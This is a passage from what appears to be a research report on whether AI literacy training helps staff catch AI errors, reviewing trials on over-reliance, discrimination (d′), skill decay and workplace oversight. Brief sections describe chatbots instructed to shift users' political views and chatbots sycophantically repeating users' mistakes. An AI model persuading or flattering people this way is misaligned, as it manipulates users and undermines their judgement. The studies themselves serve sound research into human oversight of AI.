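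Surveys can't show whether training makes people better at catching AI errors, because of selection bias. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians choosing treatments with an AI system. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the system recommended as those who were "extremely familiar". But the "extremely familiar" group may have been better doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) found that nurses in a Romanian hospital who knew more about AI law followed the procedures for an AI warning system more often. The link between past training and following the procedures was no longer significant after statistical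 weighting.

Teaching people facts about AI is fairly easy. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which five three-minute videos raised people's knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it, compared with a control group that spent the same amount of time. A harder test is whether training improves people's decisions about AI output.

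### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person can catch more AI errors simply by rejecting more of everything. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone tells correct from incorrect AI output, separately from how suspicious they are in general:

d′ = Z(share of wrong output rejected) − Z(share of correct output rejected)

Z gives the point below which a given share of a normal distribution falls, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1, and Z(0.16) is about −1. A caseworker who decides by coin toss rejects half of the wrong letters and half of the correct ones, so her d′ is 0. If she rejects 84 per cent of the wrong letters and 16 per cent of the correct ones, her d′ is about 2.

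Suppose she checks 2,000 AI-drafted letters a year, of which 200 are wrong. Two different courses could each lead her to catch 26 more errors:

| | Wrong letters held back | Correct letters held back | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 60% (120) | 10% (180) | 1.53 |
| After a course that makes her more suspicious | 73% (146) | 18% (about 320) | 1.53 |
| After a course that improves her judgement | 73% (146) | 10% (180) | 1.89 |

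The trainee catches the same number of errors after either course, but the first course makes her hold back about 140 more correct letters than the second. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught would rate the two courses equally good.

Training that makes people more suspicious of AI output can still be worthwhile. If each correct letter held back wastes €3 of time and each extra error caught saves €110, the first course wastes €420 and saves €2,860. But in a hospital, rejecting a correct diagnosis can hurt a patient as much as accepting a wrong one.

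Puppart and Aru's own trial shows how this can happen. They randomly gave Estonian pupils in their last year of school one of two texts about ChatGPT. The control text briefly introduced the chatbot and its strengths. The other text, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT generates answers, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips for using it wisely. The 36 pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong half the time, and decided whether to adopt it.

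Pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. They accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, against 55.9 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected far more correct answers, a statistically significant difference.

| | Control text | AI literacy text |
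|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Z for wrong answers | −0.148 | 0.033 |
| Z for correct answers | −0.874 | −0.336 |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The literacy text seems to have halved the pupils' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′), even though they accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. This calculation is only illustrative, because it uses group averages and each pupil saw just four wrong and four correct answers. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the fall in d′ would be about ±0.6, so the text may have done no harm. But the trial makes it unlikely that a four-minute text of this kind greatly improves judgement.

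The pupils also had trouble finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, succeeding only 22 times out of 69.

### Trained doctors who follow wrong advice

Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

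Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. Only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors, and half of the cases in the group given planted errors contained no error. A doctor who read a wrong recommendation therefore probably lost considerably more than 14 points on that case.

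All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows how vulnerable trained doctors remain to AI errors but not whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

A companion trial also lacked an untrained group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 doctors trained to use language models completed similar cases, half with access to a model. Those with the model scored 71.4 per cent and those without 42.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that doctors critically need AI education, but the trial shows only that access to the model helped doctors who had already taken a course.

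The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the trained doctors must have ignored or changed a good deal of correct advice, or never asked for it. Together, the two trials suggest that after 20 hours of training, doctors are still prone to relying on AI both too much and too little.

Job experience offers some protection against AI errors, but not much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell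 from 82 to 46 per cent.

### A prompting course that may have made things worse

Much AI training teaches people how to get more out of the tools. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested a short course of this kind in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents that gave an overview of how to prompt it effectively.

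About half of the consultants worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to have everything they needed, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time taken | Graders' rating of coherence (1–10) |
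|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

GPT-4 clearly made consultants more likely to choose the wrong brand. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes this to over-reliance on AI rather than ignorance of the task, which fits the high score of the group without AI. It is less certain that the overview made consultants' choices worse. The group that received it scored about 10 points lower than the group that used GPT-4 without it, but the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level and comes from a single case.

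The time taken is better evidence that the overview changed how people worked. Consultants who received it spent significantly less time on the case than those who had only GPT-4. They also wrote recommendations that graders, who didn't know the right answer, found more coherent, so a manager would have found their reports the most convincing even though they performed worst.

On a separate set of tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, the prompting overview helped a little. Graders gave the work 5.86 out of 10 with the overview, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone and 4.38 without AI. A prompting course can therefore improve most of a person's work but make them worse at noticing when AI fails. Firms that applied to Britain's AI training fund were far more interested in learning to use AI than in learning to check it, so many subsidised courses probably resemble this overview.

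The overview was not designed to teach people to find errors, so the trial is not evidence that courses with that aim backfire. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023 and would probably get this case right. But the consultants had trouble because nothing in GPT-4's answer showed that it was wrong, and a better model's mistakes may be even harder to notice.

### Two courses built on practice

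The better results come from training in which people worked through examples. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils first discussed common problems in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary. None of these examples appeared in the later test.

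Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5 per cent of these poor prompts, against 66.7 per cent in the comparison group. The two groups used the good prompts about equally often. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent in the comparison group. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3, an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations.

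The researchers did not assign pupils to groups at random, which seriously limits these results. Whole classes attended the workshop or not according to their timetables, so one group may have been better at science from the start. The researchers also dropped 27 of the original 162 pupils because they had attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent, the workshop would look better than it was. Pupils who attended were only slightly better at telling good prompts from poor ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), and that difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils act on doubts they already had.

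The most direct measurement of discrimination comes from training for American intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether images are real. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 analysts a 30-minute session with an expert. It used 50 AI-generated images to show typical signs of AI, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and objects that could not work. It also used 7 real images with harmless flaws, such as compression marks, so that analysts would learn not to treat every oddity as proof of a fake.

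Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 afterwards. The researchers had split the images into two sets. One group saw set A first and set B second, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The researchers report that training raised accuracy by 9 points, almost entirely because analysts got better at recognising real images. Their own regression estimates support a smaller gain:

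| | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who saw set A first | 72% | 73% | 1 point |
| Analysts who saw set B first | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

The reported 9 points is the difference between these two gains. Both groups had the same training, so the difference mostly reflects the images. Set B was harder, which raised the measured gain for analysts who moved from B to A and lowered it for those who moved from A to B. The average of the two gains, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate of how much accuracy changed after the training. Calculated the same way, accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 points on real ones, so the analysts mainly got better at spotting fakes.

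The more important result still holds after this correction, because Kamali and colleagues calculated d′ by averaging over both orders, which cancels out the difference between the sets. Participants' d′ rose by 0.36, with only a small, non-significant shift towards calling images fake. This is the same improvement in judgement that the second course gave the caseworker in the example, who caught 26 more wrong letters a year without holding back any more correct ones.

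All the analysts took the training, so practice on the first 40 images may have produced part of the gain. They took the second test straight after the session, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted. Spotting fake photographs is also only partly comparable to checking a letter, because the signs of a fake are in the picture itself, whereas a benefit letter that cites last year's income limit looks normal.

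### When a warning is enough

Some short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru report that Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a brief warning that an AI system does worse on data unlike what it has seen before, and that Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which participants classified fictional tissue samples with the help of a biased AI system. Warnings about the system's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias.

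Chiang and Yin's warning, unlike the Estonian text, told people when to be careful. A person who knows that the system struggles with unfamiliar cases can check those and trust the rest. The Estonian pupils learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which they probably knew already, but had no way of telling which puzzles it would get wrong.

The largest trial of a warning was about persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and that people can prompt them to manipulate. Without a warning, people's views moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this roughly in half and did not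 significantly lower their general trust in AI. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no further protection.

This is an impressive result for a warning that takes under a minute to read, but resisting persuasion is easier than finding errors. Every chatbot in the study was trying to persuade, so resistance was always the right response, and the warned participants never had to tell good arguments from bad ones.

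In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 people either to watch a video on the history of AI or to play a game in which they acted as a language model being trained. Players chose the most likely next word, imitated good answers and learned which responses earn a reward. They rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, and their odds of giving in to a persuasive chatbot were 42 per cent lower. The chatbots persuaded fewer of the players in all three test situations, including one in which the chatbot asked for a donation to a children's charity, so some of the effect may have been general wariness. However, the players who did pay gave more to the charity and less to a chatbot that simply demanded money.

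### What the practice needs to include

Research on AI-generated images offers the clearest comparison between telling people about errors and showing them examples. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bray and co-authors in which written checklists of warning signs, without example images or feedback, led to no significant improvement. In a 2026 comparison of five kinds of lesson, Geissler and co-authors found that pointing out typical flaws worked best.

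Training with examples alone can make people worse at recognising real content. In a study by Chen and co-authors, also cited by Kamali and colleagues, training on AI-generated faces made people almost 20 points better at recognising fakes but 5 points worse at recognising real faces.

Practice at finding AI mistakes has also backfired. In an experiment with 234 participants, *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people could learn when to rely on an AI system by "debugging" it, which meant examining its advice critically. The exercise led people to rely on the system less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. A course made up only of an AI system's worst mistakes could easily have the same effect, so the material should include plenty of correct output, ideally some that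 looks suspicious.

Specific advice without practice seems to change little. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. All watched a short video on AI literacy. About half, chosen at random, then learned general prompting tips, while the others learned strategies against this tendency, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking the chatbot for criticism.

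The specific advice made the chatbot much less likely to repeat a user's mistakes in exactly the same positions in the ranking, but it did not reduce the overall share of mistakes the chatbot repeated or make participants' final rankings more accurate. Participants learned to ask better questions but did not find out which of their answers were wrong.

Showing people the correct answer after each piece of AI advice may be the most useful thing a course can offer. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received this feedback on a language model's advice and, within a few rounds, adjusted how much they relied on the model to how accurate it was. The researchers point out that people rarely get such feedback in real life, since they mostly consult AI about things they don't know and may learn the truth late or never.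 An employer can provide it in training, for example by using old cases whose outcome is known.

People also need to know enough about the task to use what they learn. In a 2022 follow-up to their earlier work, Chiang and Yin tested tutorials about machine learning. An interactive tutorial about the specific model people were going to use reduced over-reliance, but only among those who were good at the task themselves. None of the tutorials made a difference to the weaker performers.

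For the benefits office, these results favour practice on a mix of wrong and correct letters, with immediate feedback when caseworkers accept a wrong letter or reject a correct one. Nobody has compared such a course with no training. If Chiang and Yin's result holds for caseworkers, the course would mostly help those who already know the benefit rules.

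## How long does the skill last, and is it used at work?

Most trials of AI training tested people very soon afterwards, but employers need staff to catch errors months later, while busy with other work. A caseworker can lose the benefit of a good course because she forgets what she learned, because a new AI system makes mistakes the course did not cover, or because her job gives her little reason or opportunity to check the AI's output.

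### How fast people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints those results and repeats the analysis for physical skills alone, using research published up to 1998. The table shows the average change since the end of training, in standard deviations.

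| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy of physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 3 to 6 months | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 6 to 12 months | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| Over a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

A loss of 1.27σ would take someone who finished training with an average score down to about the 10th percentile of scores at the end of the course. The losses do not grow steadily down the table, because each row draws on different studies. Tatel's figure for three to six months comes from only two results, and Arthur and colleagues' figure for more than a year comes from three.

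*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, pools 457 reports and estimates that people lose 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy for every month without practice. Half of the accuracy they gained in training is gone after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months.

These are physical skills, whereas checking a letter is mental work. Arthur and colleagues found that performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks scored for accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks scored for speed, which suggests that the ability to spot errors would also decline more. However, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), which covers only research relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38σ and no clear link between the loss and the time since training. An AI course will probably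 lose a good part of its effect within a year, but how much is unknown.

Hospitals have closely studied how staff forget resuscitation, which they need to do well even though many seldom do it. *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* describes a course for 57 nurses in the children's department of a hospital in a poorer country.

| | Before the course | Just after | Six months later |
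|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on a knowledge test | 58% | 83% | 76% |
| Nurses who performed CPR well alone | 0% | 63% | 16% |
| Nurses who gave good chest compressions in a pair | 28% | 86% | 63% |
| Nurses who gave breaths well with a hand-held pump and mask | 25% | 93% | 97% |

After six months, written test results still suggested that the course had worked, but only one nurse in six could perform CPR well alone. The pump and mask may have been the exception because nurses on a children's ward use them more often, though the study did not test that.

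Smith (1999), in *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of BCLS and ACLS Skills*, found a similar problem among nurses at an American army hospital. The nurses were retrained, then randomly assigned to take a final test after 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. The pass rate in basic life support was 63 per cent after three months and 58 per cent after twelve. In advanced life support, it was 30 per cent after three months and 14 per cent after twelve. Each group had only about 13 nurses, so the exact figures are unreliable, but holding a certificate in advanced life support was clearly a poor guide to whether a nurse could provide it.

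Other results are more encouraging. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a review of lessons for schoolchildren, found that pupils kept their skills for at least two to four months, and that the later declines were not statistically significant. Some apparent forgetting may also be a failure to learn the skill in the first place. Anderson, Gaetz and Masse (2011), in *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace*, gave 257 paid first-aiders a simulated choking emergency. Of those who had trained three to six months earlier, 80 per cent placed their hands correctly for an abdominal thrust, compared with 14 per cent of those who had trained in the past month. Forgetting cannot explain why the more recently trained group did worse. The groups were small and had different instructors, and many of the first-aiders had probably never mastered the technique.

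There is better evidence on how to prevent forgetting than on how fast people forget. The American Heart Association's *Resuscitation Education Science* (2025) cites seven randomised trials that compared short CPR refreshers, one to six months apart, with no refreshers. People with refreshers generally did better, and in one trial the nurses who practised every month were the most likely to perform excellent CPR a year later. But more frequent sessions reduced attendance. Lee's *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (2026) reviews 20 studies and concludes that the structure and spacing of practice seem to matter more than total hours. An employer with two hours for AI training would therefore probably do better with ten minutes every month than with a single two-hour session.

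The closest parallel to a short AI literacy lesson is a trial of tips for spotting false news. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues surveyed 4,907 Americans and showed a random subset ten tips from a Facebook campaign, such as to be sceptical of shocking headlines. Everyone then rated the accuracy of real headlines on a four-point scale. The tips widened the gap between ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 0.146 points. About three weeks later, the gain was 0.050 points, roughly a third of its original size. If it kept shrinking at that pace, it would halve every 13 days, although two measurements are too few to establish a pace.

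The same trial in India was less encouraging. Among well-educated people who took the survey online, the tips improved discernment by 0.063 points at first. A few weeks later, when fewer than half of them were still taking part, there was no detectable improvement. In a mostly rural area, the tips had no detectable effect even at first. In the United States, the researchers could observe the browsing of a smaller group, and the tips did not measurably change how often people in that group visited false news sites. The tips helped some people judge headlines in a survey, but there was no sign that people used them in ordinary life.

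### When the AI system changes

Even if a caseworker forgets nothing from her training, some of it will go out of date when her office replaces the AI system or its supplier updates it. Economists have found a similar problem with occupational skills. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), by Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, compared people with vocational and general education in 11 countries. Vocational education made it easier to find a first job, but this advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems. Hanushek and colleagues argue that people with general education adapt better when technology changes.

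One weakness of this comparison is that the older workers went to school decades before the younger ones, and the kind of person who chose vocational education may have changed in between. Deming and Noray's *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020) provides more direct evidence. It used job advertisements to measure how fast the skills employers ask for change in each occupation. Graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering start on much higher pay than others, but their advantage shrinks quickly, by more than half in the first decade according to an earlier version of the study. Their skills are most valuable when new, and many later move into occupations that change more slowly.

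Skills for spotting AI errors may become outdated much faster. The intelligence analysts' session taught them to look for malformed hands and waxy skin, which developers of image generators have good reason to eliminate. A caseworker might learn that her system confuses two types of benefit, but a few months later a new version may have fixed that error and started getting dates wrong. If she keeps looking for the old error, the course may distract her from the new one.

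AI systems are also taking on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

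These figures come mainly from software tasks, so they do not directly describe a benefits office. But an office that uses AI to draft single letters may soon ask it to process a whole backlog of claims, looking up incomes and applying the rules without a person in between. A reviewer with half an hour to check 27 hours' worth of work can redo less than 2 per cent of it. She has to decide which parts to examine, which a course on reading single letters would not have taught her.

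The earlier example of a caseworker whose course improves her judgement shows how forgetting and obsolescence add up. She catches 60 per cent of wrong letters before the course and 73 per cent after it. Suppose she loses one of the 13 points she gained every month, so that half are gone after six and a half months, as with physical skills. Suppose also that after six months a new version of the system makes half of what she still knows useless.

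| | Average gain over the year | Extra wrong letters caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps everything she learned | 13 points | 26 |
| She forgets | 7 points | 14 |
| She forgets, and the system changes | 6 points | 12 |

If the course costs €300 and each extra catch saves €110, it still pays for itself in the first year. But almost none of the benefit remains in the second year, so staff trained only once will soon perform about as they did before the course.

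The training that worked best in trials gave people practice with a particular kind of mistake, but that sort of training also goes out of date fastest. A general warning that AI makes mistakes will still be true in ten years, but it helps little. The most durable useful lesson for the caseworker is probably to check the letter against the benefit rules instead of judging whether it looks right, since that works whichever system wrote it.

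Employers can also update the specific part cheaply. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. An office could send its caseworkers a page of such descriptions with every update, if somebody first tests the new version to find where it fails.

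### When errors are rare

The estimates of forgetting are for skills people have stopped using, whereas the caseworker checks letters every day. Daily checking should help her keep the skill, but she practises catching errors only when there are errors to catch, and a good AI system makes few.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

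If these rates held for benefit letters, a caseworker who saw 2,000 letters a year would miss 32 of the 200 errors made by a system that gets one letter in ten wrong, and 6 of the 20 made by a system that gets one in a hundred wrong. Claimants would be much better off with the second system, but missed errors would fall only about fivefold, while total errors would fall tenfold.

Much of the effect of rarity may come from the volunteers falling into the habit of pressing "no". When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back a hasty answer, the effect largely disappeared, which is a good reason to let caseworkers recall a letter shortly after approving it. But haste does not explain all of it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When they saw the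 same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when problems are rare, people mostly become less ready to report them, while their ability to recognise them (d′) stays roughly the same. If so, a course that sharpens a caseworker's judgement will not stop her from becoming too trusting once the system has been right 99 times in a row. In the same experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback made people more alert again. Planting errors in AI output could do the same for the people who check it.

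### Losing the expertise needed to check

Relying on AI may also weaken the knowledge that people need to check it. As of October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, had found only one study that tested this directly in medicine. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

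Once the study's centres had AI, a lottery decided which examinations would use it, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The fall therefore cannot have come from doctors saving AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas.

The comparison over time is much weaker, because it resembles the before-and-after comparisons that misled early evaluators of job training. Patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have had less time for each patient. Three months also seems short for experienced doctors to lose a skill. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for its prompts, a habit that might be easier to reverse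 than a loss of expertise.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), however, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent, because a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The trial is probably the Norwegian one reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), which used a different measure, the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

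Outside medicine, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve and let a random group use an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. But among assistant users, those who relied on it heavily did much better only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

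A single task of about twenty minutes cannot show what happens after a year of daily use, and Cruces and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who had relied on AI did worse without it. Experienced staff probably keep most of their expertise for some time, but newcomers may be at greater risk. Today's caseworkers learned the benefit rules by writing letters themselves, and someone who joins after AI has taken over the drafting may never know the rules as well. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, the tutorial on the AI model helped only people who were already good at the task, so an office that stops producing expert caseworkers would also get less out of its AI courses. Having each new caseworker draft some letters without AI would take time but might prevent this.

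### Why earnings gains can outlast the skill

Project QUEST's long-lasting earnings gains don't show that trainees kept the skills they learned, because earnings can stay high without them. A nurse who has forgotten half of her course can still earn more because it got her a qualification and a nursing job, and she has since gained years of experience.

The caseworker gets no such lasting advantage from an AI course. Whether she catches an error in a letter depends on what she knows and how carefully she reads that day. If a course worked perfectly for a year and then lost its effect, a nurse could still be better paid for a decade, but a caseworker's training would protect only the claimants whose letters she checked that year.

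Earnings also depend on what people learn on the job after the course, so long-run earnings reflect both the course and everything it led to. An AI course leads to further learning only if the employer arranges it.

### What the job has to supply

Psychologists call the use of a trained skill at work "transfer". *Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies and found that people were more likely to use what they had learned if they were able, conscientious and motivated, and if their workplace supported them. Motivation and the workplace mattered more for "open" skills, such as leadership, where people must judge what to do, than for "closed" skills with a fixed procedure, such as using software. Checking AI output is closer to an open skill, because errors can take many forms. These findings are correlations, though, and they look stronger when the same people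 rate both their workplace and their own use of the skill.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking AI output, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13 per cent said they always did. Some had stopped because the AI had usually been right, and others said checking defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. About one in nine said they checked when an answer looked suspicious, which will not catch errors that look normal.

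Even the 75 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overstate good habits. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on wrong output, but few measured whether people doubted it or looked anything up. So when people miss an error, it is often unclear whether they trusted the AI, had no time to check, or checked and still missed it. Training might help with misplaced trust and failed checks, but not with lack of time.

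The time employees spend checking is likely to cost an employer more than the course does. If looking up the relevant rule takes a caseworker one extra minute per letter, 2,000 letters a year take about 33 extra hours, which cost the office €1,000 at €30 an hour. If those checks lead her to catch 26 more wrong letters, they save €2,860 in total, which is more than the time costs. But the office keeps only €260 of that saving, so it has no more reason to pay for the time than for the course.

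According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when it cites its sources, because sources make the answers easier to check. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes, which are the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects. An office may therefore gain more from a system that links every figure in a letter to the rule behind it than from a warning on every page.

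A caseworker who finds an error also needs the authority to act on it. If she must get a supervisor's signature to hold back a letter but can approve it with a click, she has an incentive to approve it. Courts increasingly hold people and organisations responsible for checking AI output. Blanchard and colleagues describe a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot, and judges who penalised lawyers for filing invented citations. Such rulings give employers a reason to let staff stop wrong answers, but employers could also make junior staff sign for output they have no time to check.

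Third, a job must give workers feedback on the errors they missed. Complaints provide some, but underpaid claimants are far more likely to complain than overpaid ones. A caseworker who learned only from complaints would get good at spotting underpayments but keep missing overpayments. If a colleague rechecked a random sample of approved letters, the caseworker would see her errors more accurately, and managers could see whether the skill was fading.

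Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that training and better conditions are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for mistakes onto the person overseeing the system. A caseworker who has two minutes to check each letter and must put her name on the approval would be in that position.

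Green's conclusion about people's abilities is somewhat too pessimistic, since some of the training trials did improve judgement, and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors prevents a good deal of harm. Removing the reviewer would help only if the office stopped using the system or made it much more accurate. But he is right that a policy can rely on human oversight that nobody has tested. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm.

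Pilots' regular checks apply part of this idea, because an examiner tests the pilot before the airline may rely on them. Green would also test the conditions the person works under. For a hiring system under Article 26(2), that would mean testing the oversight with ordinary recruiters, under their usual deadlines and with the power they will actually have to overrule the ranking. If they failed, the employer could give them more time, buy a system that is easier to check, or not use AI for that decision.

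## How should AI literacy programmes be measured?

Green would require evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it. Few employers collect such evidence, and attendance lists do not provide it. An evaluation has to establish how many AI errors people catch in their own work, how much correct output they wrongly reject, and how they would have done on both without the course.

### What to test, and when

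The most direct measure is a test with planted mistakes, for example in old benefit letters. The office should choose mistakes that its current system makes, which it can find in complaints and its own checks, and leave most of the letters correct. A few of the correct letters should look odd, so that a caseworker can't score well by rejecting anything unusual.

The office should also record whether she corrects the mistakes she finds, because the Estonian pupils who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT usually failed to find the right one. Counting wrong and correct letters separately lets the office calculate d′.

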